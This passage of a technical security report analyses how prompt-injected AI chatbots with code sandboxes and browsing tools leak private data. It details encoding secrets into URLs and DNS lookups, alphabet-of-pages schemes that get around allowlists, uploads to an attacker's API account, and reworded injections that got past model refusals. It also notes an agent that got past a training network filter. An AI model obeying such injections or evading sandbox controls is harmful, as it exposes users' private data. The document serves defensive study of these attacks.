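A provider could object that the sandbox works as designed and that the browsing tool is the whole problem. This objection has considerable merit, because the browsing tool could leak the conversation even without a sandbox. That is a strong reason to control outgoing requests.

The browsing tool cannot detect a leak from the request alone, because a harmless request can be identical to a harmful one. A request leaks data if its address depends on what is in the spreadsheet, and the tool cannot determine that by looking at a single request.

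McLean points out that possibilistic security properties belong to the full set of a system's possible runs, not to any single run. For example, a system in which every public output can occur with every secret input is secure in the possibilistic sense, because an output rules out no secret input. If we remove every run except those in which the public output repeats the secret input, the remaining system reveals every secret input, although each of its runs was also possible in the secure one. A browsing tool that inspects requests one at a time can therefore stop suspicious addresses but cannot establish noninterference. To do that, it would need to know how the model arrived at each address, or accept only requests that the model could not have influenced after reading the file.

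The sandbox can't solve the problem alone either, except by withholding the results that make it useful. Whoever builds the application that joins the two tools is mainly responsible, since that application controls what text can pass between them.

### What would make the combination safe

The combination is safe in the strict sense if view(*a*, *x*) is the same for every *x*, where the view includes everything that reaches the attacker. This covers the addresses, number, order and timing of requests, since any of these can vary with private data.

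One way to achieve this is to make every web request before the model reads the file. The chatbot could fetch the industry figures first, then lose web access for the rest of the conversation. The requests could not depend on the spreadsheet, as long as the manager's questions revealed nothing from it. Software outside the model could instead track what comes from the file and block any request that depends on it. To satisfy noninterference, the software would have to track implicit flows as well as copied text.

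Strict noninterference would also block some requests that the manager wants, such as sending an employee's licence number to the official register to check that it is valid. Goguen and Meseguer's approach can also express "downgrading", the deliberate release of information to a less restricted class. A workable rule might let the chatbot send the register that licence number and nothing else from the spreadsheet. Masking would serve the same purpose if the manager, rather than the model, chose both the number and the address it is sent to.

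Complete enforcement can take a lot of resources. Lampson suggested that a customer willing to accept some leakage could instead limit how much data passes through covert channels, which are effects, such as system load, not meant for communication. A provider can limit web requests in the same way. If the model can choose only between two fixed pages, each choice reveals at most one bit, apart from what its timing reveals, whereas a nine-digit identity number takes about 30 bits.

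## How much a web request can carry, and the rules that limit it

Most browsing tools let the model choose from far more than two pages. If the model can write any address it likes, one request can carry far more than the finance director's identity number. Anthropic and OpenAI have therefore restricted which addresses their models may request. Researchers have repeatedly found ways around these rules, but the later methods carry much less data per request than the early ones.

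### What an address carries

A web address has three parts in which a model can put data.

| Part of the address | Ordinary content | With an identity number |
|---|---|---|
| Hostname | `news.` before the site's name | `123456789.` before the site's name |
| Path | `/2026/wages` | `/2026/123456789` |
| Query string | `?page=2` | `?page=123456789` |

The website's server receives the path and the query string because it needs them to decide which page to return. The hostname can also reach an attacker through DNS, the system that turns domain names into network addresses. The browsing tool normally has to look up the hostname before it can connect to a site, and DNS passes the name from server to server. An attacker who owns a domain can run the last of these servers and read a number placed in the hostname, even if the tool never requests the page.

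Anthropic's fetch tool makes only GET requests, which browsers use to read pages, and not POST requests, which usually submit forms. In *The Read-Only Lie*, the blogger dyb objects that "read-only" describes the request's method, not the flow of information. A GET request is meant to leave the website unchanged, but the server still receives the requested address.

The user is unlikely to notice a leak. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) explains that people approve a tool such as web search as a whole, without seeing the individual requests it will make, and that the interface then typically shows them a shortened address or a summary. Leaks are also hard to detect automatically, because ordinary websites often put encoded values in their addresses and a detector that flagged encoded text would raise many false alarms.

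### Requests from the user's own app

The chat window, like the browsing tool, can send an address, as it did in the image leak that OpenAI responded to in December 2023. The model includes an image in its reply by writing the image's address in Markdown, a simple notation for formatting text. As soon as the reply appears, the manager's computer requests the image and sends out any identity number in the address. Willison describes this "Markdown exfiltration" as a common form of attack.

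A provider can close this route by refusing to load outside images. According to Embrace The Red, Microsoft did roughly this for Bing Chat in 2023, using a header that limits which content the browser may load. But Willison quotes a researcher who reported an image leak in Google's Antigravity and was told it was intended behaviour.

An allowlist in the browser may also cover only part of the route the data takes. trackr.live's *The Model Writes the URL That Leaks Your Data* traces two leaks, EchoLeak and SearchLeak, to image requests, and notes that a permitted server can make the final request for the browser. In that case, the browser contacts only the permitted server, which then contacts the attacker's server.

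Link previews in messaging apps create a similar problem. When someone posts a link in Slack, Slack may fetch the page to show a preview. Willison (2024) warns that if a chatbot with access to private data posts in Slack, a prompt injection could make it post a link containing that data, and Slack would send the data to the attacker when it fetched the preview. Apps that post to Slack can turn off previews for their own messages. PromptArmor points out that without a preview, the attacker would typically need the user to click the link. The company found that OpenClaw, an AI agent that people can control through messaging apps, was exposed to this kind of leak by default when used with Telegram.

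A rule built into the browsing tool does not cover any of these requests. The provider also has to apply a check to the chat window, and whoever connects a chatbot to a messaging app has to deal with the previews.

### Counting the bits

If the model can choose among N addresses and the attacker can see which one it requests, that request carries at most log2 N bits, the number of yes-or-no answers needed to pick out one of N equally likely options. A series of k requests, received in order, can form N^k different sequences, so it carries at most k × log2 N bits.

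There are a billion nine-digit numbers, counting those that begin with zeros, and log2 of a billion is about 29.9. To be able to receive any of these numbers, the attacker needs enough requests for N^k to reach a billion.

| Addresses to choose from | Bits per request | Requests for a nine-digit number |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 30 |
| 10 | 3.3 | 9 |
| 27 | 4.75 | 7 |
| 36 | 5.2 | 6 |
| 1,000 | 10.0 | 3 |
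| 31,623 | 14.9 | 2 |

A model that writes its own addresses has far more to choose from. If an address has room for 1,000 characters, each drawn from a set of 64, then each character carries six bits and the address carries 6,000. Five characters can hold an identity number, so one address can hold 200 identity numbers, and ten addresses can hold the whole identity column of a spreadsheet with 2,000 rows.

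Limiting the model to 1,000 fixed addresses cuts what each request can carry from 6,000 bits to about ten. The attacker would then need 6,000 requests to get all 2,000 numbers in the column but only three to get the finance director's, so the limit protects the whole column much better than it protects any one person.

These counts assume that the attacker knows the order of the requests. If they arrive out of order, the attacker may have the right digits but not know their order. One remedy is to make a separate page for each digit in each position. A nine-digit number then requires a list of 90 addresses, from which the model requests nine.

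### Can a model split data reliably?

The formula gives an upper limit, but a model may make mistakes when it has to send data in pieces. Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Silent Egress* by running Qwen2.5, a small open model with about seven billion parameters, on their own machines. They asked the model to summarise a web page while a secret, such as an API key, was in its context. The page contained an injected instruction to send the secret to a server they controlled.

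The instruction appeared in the page's title, description, body or link text, and the page was delivered either directly or through redirects. Half the runs used an instruction to send the whole secret in one request, and the other half used an instruction to send it as four pieces in separate requests. Each of the 16 combinations was run 30 times.

The model contacted the researchers' server in 423 of the 480 runs: 238 of the 240 that called for one request and 185 of the 240 that called for four. In 95% of the successful attacks, the answer shown to the user looked harmless. In 120 control runs with harmless pages, the model never contacted the server.

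Splitting the secret made the attack less reliable but harder to spot. The share of runs in which the first request contained recognisable sensitive data fell from 97% to 26%. However, Lan and colleagues define a measure of how often all four pieces arrived but report no value for it, so the attacker may have been unable to rebuild the secret in many of the 185 runs. They also report that sensitive data appeared in the first three requests in only 16% of these runs. By their own definition, this figure should be at least 26%, because it includes the first request.

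The paper acknowledges that the test also favoured the attacker, because the secret was already in the context and the model had almost no other instructions. Lan and colleagues suggest that more capable models might be easier to exploit because they follow instructions better, but they did not test any. Their rates are therefore weak evidence of how often ChatGPT or Claude would leak. A code sandbox would make splitting more reliable for any model.

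The researchers then tested each defence in 30 runs against a single-request attack in the body of the page. A system prompt that told the model never to follow instructions from web content let 20 attacks through, and marking the page as untrusted text let all 30 through. Using both let 17 through, but with so few runs, the difference between 20 and 17 could easily be chance. An allowlist of domains blocked all 30.

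Filters that checked the content of web addresses also stopped every leak in the test, but they would probably miss the spreadsheet's identity numbers. One filter looked for words such as "password" and "token". Another measured how varied the characters were in any value longer than ten characters, and blocked values above four bits per character. A nine-digit number is too short for that filter to check, and a longer string of digits cannot exceed about 3.3 bits per character.

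The result for this second filter is odd in another way, because the model never tried to send the secret while the filter was on. Lan and colleagues suggest that the model avoided random-looking values under monitoring. But the filter they describe checks finished addresses, and they do not explain how the model could have known about it.

Another successful defence, called "redirect detection", blocked numeric network addresses, certain domain endings and paths containing words such as "collect" or "steal". Despite its name, the filter did not follow redirects. An attacker could avoid it by using an ordinary domain and a path without such words.

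### Domain allowlists and redirects

The allowlist performed well because it checked only where a request was going, regardless of what it contained. The researchers deliberately chose an attacker's domain that was clearly outside the list. An allowlist protects much less if an attacker can read requests sent to a site on it.

That happened with Antigravity. Its browser could visit only listed domains by default, but Willison reports that the list included webhook.site, a legitimate service where anyone can create an address and watch the requests that reach it. dyb lists a similar case from June 2026. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had prior approval to contact Hugging Face, a legitimate site where people publish AI models, and this permission gave attackers a channel.

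Redirects can send data to an attacker even when the attacker can't read the listed site's logs. Many legitimate sites forward visitors to other addresses, and some let the link specify the destination. OpenAI explains that if a tool checks only the first domain, an attacker can route a request through a trusted site to their own server. The tool can prevent this by checking each new address before following it. Lan and colleagues note that this check doesn't help if the attacker has compromised the trusted site or taken over one of its subdomains.

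A short list also makes a general chatbot less useful. The manager's industry figures could be on the site of almost any trade association or statistics office. OpenAI adds that strict lists produce frequent warnings, which can train people to click through them without thinking. An allowlist is more practical for a business that needs figures from two or three known sources, as long as someone has checked what those sites do with the requests they receive.

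### Anthropic's rule for fetched addresses

When Anthropic released its fetch tool for developers in September 2025, it restricted the individual addresses that Claude could fetch (Willison, 2025). Claude could fetch an address that had appeared in a user's message, in the result of a tool run by the developer's software, or in an earlier search or fetch result, but not one that it had written itself.

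The rule also excluded web addresses that came from the code sandbox. Otherwise, a program could have encoded the finance director's number in an address and printed that address for Claude to fetch.

Willison thought the ban on addresses Claude constructs itself gave the most protection, because typical attacks told the model to attach private data to an address. He also warned that developers often paste outside text into the part of the request meant for the user's message, so the tool could accept an attacker's address as though the user had supplied it.

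Ayush Paul's July 2026 attack instead exploited Claude's permission to follow links found in pages it had already fetched. According to dyb, Paul built a website for a fake coffee shop. Each page had 27 links, one for each letter and one for a hyphen. In the site's text, Paul told Claude to find the user's profile by following the links letter by letter. Each link led to a page with another set of links, so Claude could spell out a name without writing an address.

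By dyb's estimate, sending the user's name, employer and home city took about 30 fetches at 4.75 bits each, or about 143 bits. The same number of fetches could have carried four identity numbers.

The design also worked if the requests arrived out of order. Each address repeated the letters spelled so far and added the next one, so an attacker could read the whole word from the longest address in the log.

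A leak can include facts the user never supplied directly. Claude had worked out the city from the name of a high school hackathon, so a filter that compared outgoing requests with stored text might have found no match.

Anthropic closed the route by removing the tool's ability to follow links from fetched pages. According to Willison (2026), the company said it had already identified the problem internally, and it paid Paul no reward. The change also affects ordinary work. Claude may be unable to go from the contents page of an online report to its chapters unless the user or a search supplies their addresses.

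dyb suggests a milder rule that would let Claude follow links only on domains the user had named in that conversation. This would protect users who reached Paul's site by accident but not those who had asked Claude to visit it. dyb also proposes watching for a rapid series of addresses that each grow by one character. That pattern fits Paul's attack closely, but an attacker could avoid it by giving the pages unrelated names.

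After Anthropic's change, search results can still give the chatbot a choice of addresses to open. An attacker with many pages in a search engine might be able to make each page stand for a letter, so that the pages the chatbot opens spell out the data. Getting the right pages to appear would take more work than generating links on a site.

### OpenAI's checks from 2023 to 2025

OpenAI's first check, the image test it introduced in December 2023, is called url_safe internally. The company did not explain how the test decided which addresses were safe. Embrace The Red says that Rehberger worked out parts of it, found ways to bypass it and presented some of those bypasses at Black Hat Europe 2024. He also found that OpenAI had not applied the test in some places, including its macOS and iOS apps.

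In 2025 Radware found no comparable restriction on the pages that ChatGPT's deep research agent could open from OpenAI's servers. Radware needed several attempts to develop its ShadowLeak attack. The agent refused a plain instruction to send an employee's name and address to an outside site, and refused again when the researchers presented the instruction as coming from the user. They then named the browsing tool and told the agent to keep trying if an attempt failed. This sometimes worked, but in some cases the agent contacted the site without including the data.

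The final version of the email told the agent to encode the name and address first, supposedly to keep them secure. The model did so, and the software that made the request received a harmless-looking string. Radware reports that this version succeeded every time in repeated tests, but does not say how many tests it ran. OpenAI reports that what appears to be the same email succeeded half the time. Radware reported the problem in June 2025, and OpenAI fixed it in early August.

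ShadowLeak sent all the data in one request because the agent could write any address. OpenAI then restricted ChatGPT to opening links exactly as provided. *ZombieAgent* describes how Radware got around this rule. An email gave ChatGPT a list of complete addresses, one for each letter, each digit and the space character. The injected instruction was to spell out the private data by opening these addresses one after another.

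To preserve the order, the researchers added numbered versions of each address. With ten versions for each letter and digit, 360 addresses are enough to spell any ten-character string of letters and digits. The finance director's number would need only the 90 addresses calculated earlier.

Radware reported the attack on 26 September 2025, and OpenAI fixed it on 16 December. In Radware's account, ChatGPT chose from a list of complete addresses without changing them, so even a perfect ban on changing addresses would have failed. The news article *ChatGPT falls to new data-pilfering attack* instead blames OpenAI for not preventing ChatGPT from adding a single letter to an address. According to the article, OpenAI's fix stopped ChatGPT from opening links from emails unless the links met certain conditions, such as appearing in a well-known public index.

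In January 2026, Willison found that the tool that saves web files in ChatGPT's sandbox had a rule of the older kind. By itself, this rule would not stop a hostile page from supplying a ready-made list.

### The public-index rule

On 28 January 2026 OpenAI described a more general rule, under which ChatGPT can load an address automatically only if that exact address is in OpenAI's index of public web addresses. OpenAI builds this index with a crawler, a program that finds public pages as a search engine does. An address that already existed on the public web, independently of anyone's conversation, is much less likely to contain a particular user's private data. If the address isn't in the index, the system either prompts the model to try another site or shows the user a warning before opening the link.

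This rule blocks the simplest version of the spreadsheet theft. An address that ends in the finance director's number is in the index only if the crawler has already found a page there. To cover every possible nine-digit number, the attacker would need a billion indexed pages.

The index must be independent of what users do, because otherwise it could collect addresses that contain their data. Willison had ChatGPT's agent visit a new test page that logged its visitors, and just over a minute later Microsoft's Bingbot crawler requested the same page. The log entry does not show how Bingbot learned of the address. OpenAI says that its own crawler has no access to conversations, accounts or personal data.

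OpenAI claims only that the agent will not quietly leak user-specific data "through the URL itself" when it fetches something. It does not promise that the pages are trustworthy or free of hostile instructions. OpenAI's technical paper, *Preventing URL-Based Data Exfiltration in Language-Model Agents*, gives the details. According to Embrace The Red, the paper acknowledges that an attacker can still leak data by assigning a letter or digit to each of several indexed pages and having the model visit them in turn.

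Rehberger had described this trick in 2023. He points out that the owner of a fairly large blog probably has 36 indexed pages, one for each letter and digit. With 36 pages the attacker needs six requests to send the identity number, and with 1,000 pages only three. Each address passes the check, but the choice of pages reveals the number through what Denning called an implicit flow.

The guarantee also depends on where OpenAI applies the check. Rehberger warns that developers at a large company may not know about a safeguard or may forget to add it to a new feature, as happened with url_safe in the apps. Yang and colleagues ran their February 2026 test after OpenAI had announced the rule, and a birthday still reached an outside server. Rehberger also believes that ChatGPT treats any address the user types as safe for the rest of the session, so a link that the manager pastes from an email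 may not need to be in the index.

### Caching pages and refusing repeat visits

Rehberger suggests two ways to make an alphabet of indexed pages harder to use. The browsing tool could keep a copy of each page for a few minutes, so a second request for it would not reach the website. Or the tool could block repeat visits to the same address within a session. He had not checked whether OpenAI already did either of these.

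Both ideas would disrupt the simplest scheme, in which each digit has one page. If the finance director's number were 417417417, the attacker's server would receive one visit each for 4, 1 and 7, and none for the six repeated digits.

But the attacker can choose a code that never repeats a page. A set of 36 pages gives about 1.4 billion sequences of six different pages, enough for every nine-digit number to have its own. If the order is lost as well, the attacker can use 12 different pages, which can be chosen from the 36 in about 1.25 billion ways. A program in the sandbox could work out such a code in a few lines. The measures would have no effect on Paul's growing addresses, which never repeat, or on nine digits sent through Radware's numbered addresses.

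Their main benefit is to limit how much an attacker can take in one session. If each of the 36 pages can be visited only once and the attacker cannot use the order of the visits, they reveal at most 36 bits, enough for one identity number. If the attacker can use the order, the limit is about 139 bits, or four numbers. If pages could be revisited, the model could keep reusing the same 36 until it had sent the entire column. An attacker can raise the limit by getting more pages indexed. For example, 1,000 pages could carry at least 33 identity numbers, even without using the order.

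Lan and colleagues suggest limiting the number of requests in each session. With 36 pages and a limit of five fetches, the model could send at most 25.8 bits. That is too little for a full identity number, but it could narrow the possibilities from a billion to about 17, and the model could send the rest in a second session. The manager's comparison might fit within five fetches, but a deep research task usually needs many more.

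## Where the sandbox's own network block has gaps

An attacker can steal the finance director's identity number through a web request even if the sandbox's network block is perfect, and real blocks sometimes have gaps. Between October 2025 and September 2026, researchers published five findings of sandboxed code sending data out by itself, in products from OpenAI, Anthropic and Amazon.

A provider can usually close these gaps without making the sandbox less useful. The path through the browsing tool is different, because the provider can't stop the sandbox from returning results that the model needs. While a gap is open, an attacker doesn't need the browsing tool, so an office would still be exposed even if it turned off web browsing or restricted which addresses the model may fetch.

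### How a name lookup carries data

Code in a sandbox can leak a number through DNS the same way a browsing tool can, by looking up a hostname that contains it. The sandbox normally sends its lookups to a resolver, a server that looks up names for other machines. A network block can stop every connection to outside addresses and still allow these lookups, because the resolver is part of the provider's own network.

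Suppose a program in the sandbox looks up the address of a name that begins with 123456789 and ends with a domain the attacker owns.

```
program → provider's resolver → public DNS → attacker's name server
```

A sandbox that blocks outside connections may still allow DNS lookups. A program can then leak a number by putting it in a name under the attacker's domain and looking that name up. The resolver has no record of the name, so it forwards the query, and the whole name reaches the attacker's server. If the program then tries to connect to the attacker's site, the block stops it, but the number has already left. The attacker also writes the reply to the lookup, so information can travel into the sandbox the same way.

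Providers have reason to leave DNS lookups on, since even a program allowed to contact only one service normally has to look up that service's name first. But it is a mistake to let the resolver look up every other name as well.

### The lookup route out of ChatGPT

OpenAI's sandbox had this gap until February 2026. *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026), by Check Point Research, the research arm of a security company, reports that ordinary attempts to reach outside hosts failed but name lookups still worked. The researchers could split data into pieces that fit into names, look up those names from the sandbox and reassemble the data on their own server.

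The attack needed a hostile instruction in the conversation, but the user didn't have to visit a hostile web page. An attacker could publish a prompt that promised better results or free access to premium features, and wait for people to paste it into ChatGPT. An attacker could also build a custom GPT, a version of ChatGPT with its own instructions and files, and put the hostile instruction there. This would have given the builder data from users' conversations, which OpenAI meant to withhold from people who build custom GPTs.

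From then on, every new message in the conversation could leak. The attacker could write the instruction to select the user's own words, text from an uploaded file or something the model had written, such as a summary. If the manager had pasted in such a prompt before uploading the staff spreadsheet, the attacker could have asked for the identity numbers, or only for the model's conclusions about which departments were overpaid.

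In Check Point's demonstration, a custom GPT acted as a personal doctor. The user uploaded a PDF of lab results with the patient's name in it, described some symptoms, and asked for help interpreting the results. The GPT gave its assessment in the chat as usual, while the researchers' server received the patient's identity and the assessment.

The researchers also used the lookups to open a remote shell, a session for running commands on a distant computer. The commands arrived in DNS replies and the results left in further lookups. Neither passed through the model, so its training to refuse harmful requests had no effect on them. An attacker can't get a comparable shell through the browsing tool, because the model has to relay every message and may refuse.

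OpenAI told Check Point that it had already identified the underlying problem, and finished deploying a fix on 20 February 2026. A forum post about later versions of ChatGPT says the sandbox could not look up Apple's site, which is consistent with that fix. Security MEA's *ChatGPT Data‑Leak Flaw Forces Rethink of AI Vendor Security* reports no indication that anyone had exploited the flaw outside the research. This is only modestly reassuring, because a victim would have seen nothing unusual to report.

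### Why ChatGPT denied that data had left

During the demonstration, the user asked ChatGPT whether it had sent the uploaded data anywhere. ChatGPT confidently said it had not and that the file was only in a secure internal location.

According to Check Point, the model operated on the assumption that its sandbox could not send data out, so it did not treat the lookups as a transfer to an outsider that called for refusal or the user's approval. The same assumption would also explain the denial.

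When the user asked about the file, the model could draw on the conversation and on what it had learned about its sandbox, which was wrong. Nothing in the context would have corrected it, because the sandbox returns what a program prints, not a record of the network traffic the program caused. The denial is therefore no evidence that the model was trying to deceive the user, but it does mean that a user can't check for a leak by asking the chatbot.

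ChatGPT didn't show its usual warning either. When a custom GPT sends data to another company through an Action, ChatGPT shows the user the destination and the data and asks for approval. A name lookup from the sandbox is not an Action, so it didn't trigger that warning.

### Amazon's "sandbox mode"

A company that builds its own chatbot can rent a sandbox instead of running one. Amazon Web Services (AWS) offers one called AgentCore Code Interpreter, which launched in August 2025, according to The Hacker News. Customers choose among a public mode with full internet access, a sandbox mode, and a VPC mode, which runs the code in a private network the customer configures.

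AWS originally advertised sandbox mode as having no external access. *AWS Bedrock AgentCore Code Interpreter’s ‘Sandbox’ mode allows DNS queries* (2026), from the security company BeyondTrust, reports a test of that claim. Researchers told the sandbox to contact a server they were monitoring. The command appeared to fail inside the sandbox, but the researchers still received the DNS lookup for the server's name.

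AWS asked for proof that the channel worked in both directions, so the researchers built a remote shell. They put up to 60 encoded characters of output in one part of each name, just under the DNS limit of 63. At six bits per character, that is 360 bits, or 12 identity numbers in the five-character code. The 2,000 numbers in the manager's spreadsheet would take 167 lookups, which a program can make without the model's help. Replies carried three characters each, but commands are usually short. The researchers also added changing values to the names so that the resolver had to contact the attacker's server instead of answering from its stored results.

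An attacker first has to get code running in the sandbox. BeyondTrust used a CSV file with a hidden instruction. If the application included the file's text in the model's prompt, the model could follow the instruction when it wrote its analysis program. BeyondTrust also points out that the sandbox came with more than 270 third-party software packages, and that a compromised package could open the channel as soon as a program loaded it. That attack would not require manipulating the model, so there would be no prompt injection to detect.

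How much data could leak depended on the permissions the customer had given the sandbox. In the demonstration, the sandbox could read the customer's files in S3, Amazon's storage service, and the researchers extracted sample customer records, API keys and revenue figures. Customers could easily grant too much access, because the default role in Amazon's starter kit let the sandbox read every S3 storage area in the account and gave it full access to the account's stored passwords and keys. An attack through one uploaded spreadsheet could therefore reach files the user had never mentioned.

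BeyondTrust reported the problem, which AWS rated 7.5 out of 10 on a standard severity scale, on 1 September 2025. AWS deployed a fix on 1 November but soon withdrew it, citing "other factors". In December, it decided to change the documentation instead, revising the description of sandbox mode from "no external access" to "limited external network access".

When BeyondTrust published its findings on 16 March 2026, AWS replied that its services were "operating as expected". It said that sandbox mode allowed DNS so that programs could use S3, and directed customers who needed complete isolation to VPC mode. The need for S3 explains why the sandbox had to look up the names of Amazon's storage servers, but not why it had to look up names in domains owned by unrelated third parties. Customers who had read the original description had no reason to expect either kind of lookup.

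AWS later closed the channel on 15 April 2026, and BeyondTrust now says that data can no longer leave this way. BeyondTrust describes only its own tests, not an attack on a real customer. But it released its demonstration code with the March report, so anyone could download a working tool for about a month before AWS closed the channel.

VPC mode may not be enough by itself. Gebala, in *AWS Bedrock AgentCore*, contends that it also leaks DNS, and notes that Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' research team, published its own account of the AgentCore channel on 7 April. BeyondTrust advised combining VPC mode with a DNS firewall, which blocks lookups for unapproved domains. A customer who used VPC mode without the firewall might have been less protected than the mode's description suggested.

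### A package server that several accounts could write to

Blocking the internet is inconvenient for people who use a sandbox for real work, because programs often need software packages that aren't installed. So OpenAI gave ChatGPT's sandboxes access to an internal server that supplied packages. The sandboxes still could not connect to the internet or to one another, but they could all reach this server.

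Check Point Research described the resulting leak on 8 September 2026 in *The Shared Clipboard Inside the Sandbox*. The package server let users attach properties, short labels with a name and a value, to the files it stored. According to IlSoftware.it's *ChatGPT, un canale nascosto permetteva di sottrarre dati tra account*, the credentials in each sandbox let programs read these properties and change some of them. Check Point wrote a value to a property from one ChatGPT account and read it from another. TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages* adds that larger data could be split across several properties and reassembled in the receiving account.

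```
victim's sandbox ⇄ package server ⇄ attacker's sandbox
```

The attacker here is another ChatGPT customer and needs no web server. A company could watch for connections to suspicious sites and find none, because the data would travel from one account to the other within OpenAI's systems.

The attacker still had to plant an instruction in the victim's session and could not read an account's data just by naming the account. eSecurity Planet's *ChatGPT Flaw Let Attackers Secretly Hijack a Victim’s AI Session* (2026) lists three ways to plant one: a prompt that the victim pastes in, a shared conversation that the victim opens and continues, or a custom GPT.

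Once the instruction was in place, the victim only had to send an ordinary message. ChatGPT answered it and, in the same turn, ran code that checked the package server for a command from the attacker. In the demonstration, the command was to fetch email from the victim's Gmail account. ChatGPT read the email through its Gmail connection, then wrote it from the sandbox to the package server, where the attacker's session collected it.

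In the spreadsheet theft, the sandbox reads the private data and the browsing tool sends it out. Here the sandbox itself sent out data that came from a connected app. The same attack could also have taken the spreadsheet, since it was already in the sandbox, and anything else the victim's session could read.

ChatGPT showed a small label, "Talked to Gmail", under its answer. But Mynavi News' *ChatGPTを悪用して他人のGmailを秘密裏に閲覧、OpenAIが対策を実施* (2026) points out that the label appeared only after ChatGPT had read the mail, so the victim had no chance to stop the theft. The label also recorded only the reading of the mail, not the transfer to another account.

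OpenAI shut down the package server involved, and the route had closed by the time Check Point finished its report. The published accounts describe Check Point's demonstration but no attacks on real users. Check Point warns that other AI platforms may have the same design.

Under Lampson's rule, the sandboxes could call the package server only if it was trusted or also confined. OpenAI could reasonably trust the server to deliver packages, but the sandboxes also depended on it to keep customers' data apart, which it did not do.

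### Uploads to an address on the allowlist

Anthropic's sandbox for developers has no internet access, but in 2025 Anthropic let the one in the Claude app connect to a short list of approved domains, mainly so that Claude could install packages. The default setting was called "Package managers only".

The list also included the address of Anthropic's API, the service through which programs use Claude. Rehberger noticed that an attacker can be an Anthropic customer too. His *Claude Pirate*, published on Embrace The Red in October 2025, describes an attack in which a program in the victim's sandbox uploads a file to this address with the attacker's API key, so Anthropic's servers store the file in the attacker's account. The connection is allowed because the address is on the allowlist, and the API accepts the upload because the key is valid.

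The attack required the default network access setting and a hostile document that the user asked Claude to summarise. Rehberger had Claude retrieve the user's most recent conversation, save it as a file in the sandbox and upload it. This worked on his first attempt. Claude then refused for some time, particularly when it saw an API key in plain view, until he found a version that worked again. He gives no success rate.

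File uploads could carry far more data than a web address or a name lookup. Rehberger cites a limit of 30 MB per file and notes that an attacker could upload several files. Even with 1,000 characters in every row, the manager's 2,000-row spreadsheet would be about 2 MB, so the whole file could leave in one upload.

Rehberger reported the problem on 25 October. Anthropic closed the report within an hour as out of scope because it concerned the safety of the model's behaviour. On 30 October Anthropic confirmed that leaks like this were in scope and that closing the report had been a mistake in its process. Its documentation already warned that Claude could be tricked into sending data to third parties, and advised users to watch what Claude was doing and stop it if necessary. But an upload is hard to notice and stop when it takes one command in the middle of a legitimate task. As a technical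 fix, Rehberger proposed letting the sandbox communicate only with the logged-in user's account.

The same route was still available the following March. In *Claudy Day*, published by Oasis Security, Luz (2026) combined it with two other flaws. One let an attacker make a link that opened Claude with a prompt already typed in, part of which was invisible to the user. The other was a redirect on Anthropic's claude.com domain that forwarded visitors to any address. An attacker could use the redirect in a Google ad that displayed claude.com but led to the prepared prompt. The victim then had to click the ad and press Enter.

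Luz's longer account, *Three Vulnerabilities, One Click* (2026), explains that he used the sandbox to avoid two protections on Claude's fetch tool. Claude refused to fetch suspicious addresses, and the tool was available only from the second message of a conversation, whereas his hidden instruction arrived in the first.

Luz's first attempt through the API also failed. He had Claude send the stolen text as a prompt using the attacker's API key, but Anthropic does not show customers the prompts sent with their keys. He then had Claude upload the text as a file, which the attacker could find in a list of uploaded files and ask Claude to read out. In the demonstration, Claude searched the victim's past conversations for one about health and uploaded it. Luz says that his prompt worked consistently, but he does not say how many times he tried it. He cites a limit of 500 MB per file, well above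 Rehberger's figure.

Anthropic fixed the invisible prompt before Luz published. In May 2026, his article still said Anthropic was working on the other problems. Oasis Security's later report, *PromptFiction*, says Anthropic has since dealt with the advertising route. It also describes a link that made Claude's desktop app submit a prompt before the user pressed Enter, which Anthropic has fixed too. But the report describes the upload channel as still working and mentions no fix for it. None of these publications reports an attack on real users.

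Rehberger thought it quite possible that other approved domains posed the same problem, but did not demonstrate it. The approved list included GitHub and the main public package libraries. Even if downloading from these sites is safe, uploading to them may not be, because anyone with an account can publish files there.

### What a network block has to cover

Blocking ordinary connections closes only one of the routes a program can use to send data out of the sandbox, so a provider has to control the others as well.

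| Route | Rule that leaves a gap | Stronger rule |
|---|---|---|
| Direct connections | Block web traffic | Block all outside connections unless a rule permits them |
| Name lookups | Let the resolver look up any name | Look up only approved names and forward no others |
| Internal services | Allow any service inside the provider's network | Prevent one account from reading what another has written |
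| Approved destinations | Check the address | Also check which account will receive the data |

The last rule is difficult to enforce from the network alone. Web connections are encrypted, so a firewall can usually identify the site but not the API key inside the request. A provider could decrypt the traffic at a gateway and inspect it there. Anthropic runs both ends of the connection to its own API, so it could also refuse uploads from a sandbox unless the key belongs to that user, but it has no such control over GitHub.

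A provider can avoid public package sites by keeping copies of the packages on an internal server, as OpenAI did. This removes one risk but adds a service that many customers share. Read-only access would have stopped the September attack, but it might not remove every signal. If one sandbox's request makes the server store a new package, another sandbox might detect this from how quickly the package arrives. Such a signal would carry far less data than a file upload, but the system would still fail a strict test of noninterference.

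Providers also need to test a block from outside the sandbox. In BeyondTrust's first experiment, the command failed, so a tester who looked only at the sandbox would have concluded that the block worked. The evidence of the leak was on the server that received the lookup. A block can also fail without an attacker. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that an agent in training had got past a network filter.

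Amazon closed the channel in its Bedrock code interpreter by improving the perimeter, and OpenAI did the same with both of the gaps that Check Point found. These fixes count against the view, which some security specialists draw from these cases, that network controls are the wrong approach. Before Amazon's fix, Ram Varadarajan, chief executive of the security company Acalvio, argued in Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Flaw in AWS Bedrock Code Interpreter Raises Alarms* that the problem was more than a bug and that perimeter controls cannot contain AI systems that run code.

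His argument is much stronger when applied to the whole chatbot, because even a complete network block can't control what the model does with the sandbox's output.

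## What model training, filters and confirmation prompts can stop

A provider that leaves both tools connected can still try to stop the theft of the finance director's identity number. It can train the model to ignore the instruction on the attacker's page. It can add a filter that catches the instruction before the model acts on it, or blocks the web request that follows. It can also have the chatbot ask the manager before sending anything. Each defence works only if the model, the filter or the manager recognises the theft in time.

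### Training the model to ignore injected instructions

Developers train a model against prompt injection by showing it attacks and teaching it the right response. One published method, SecAlign, trains the model to prefer answers that ignore an injected instruction over answers to the same input that obey it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes training the model against GPT-Red, an automated attacker, while preserving its ability to complete legitimate tasks.

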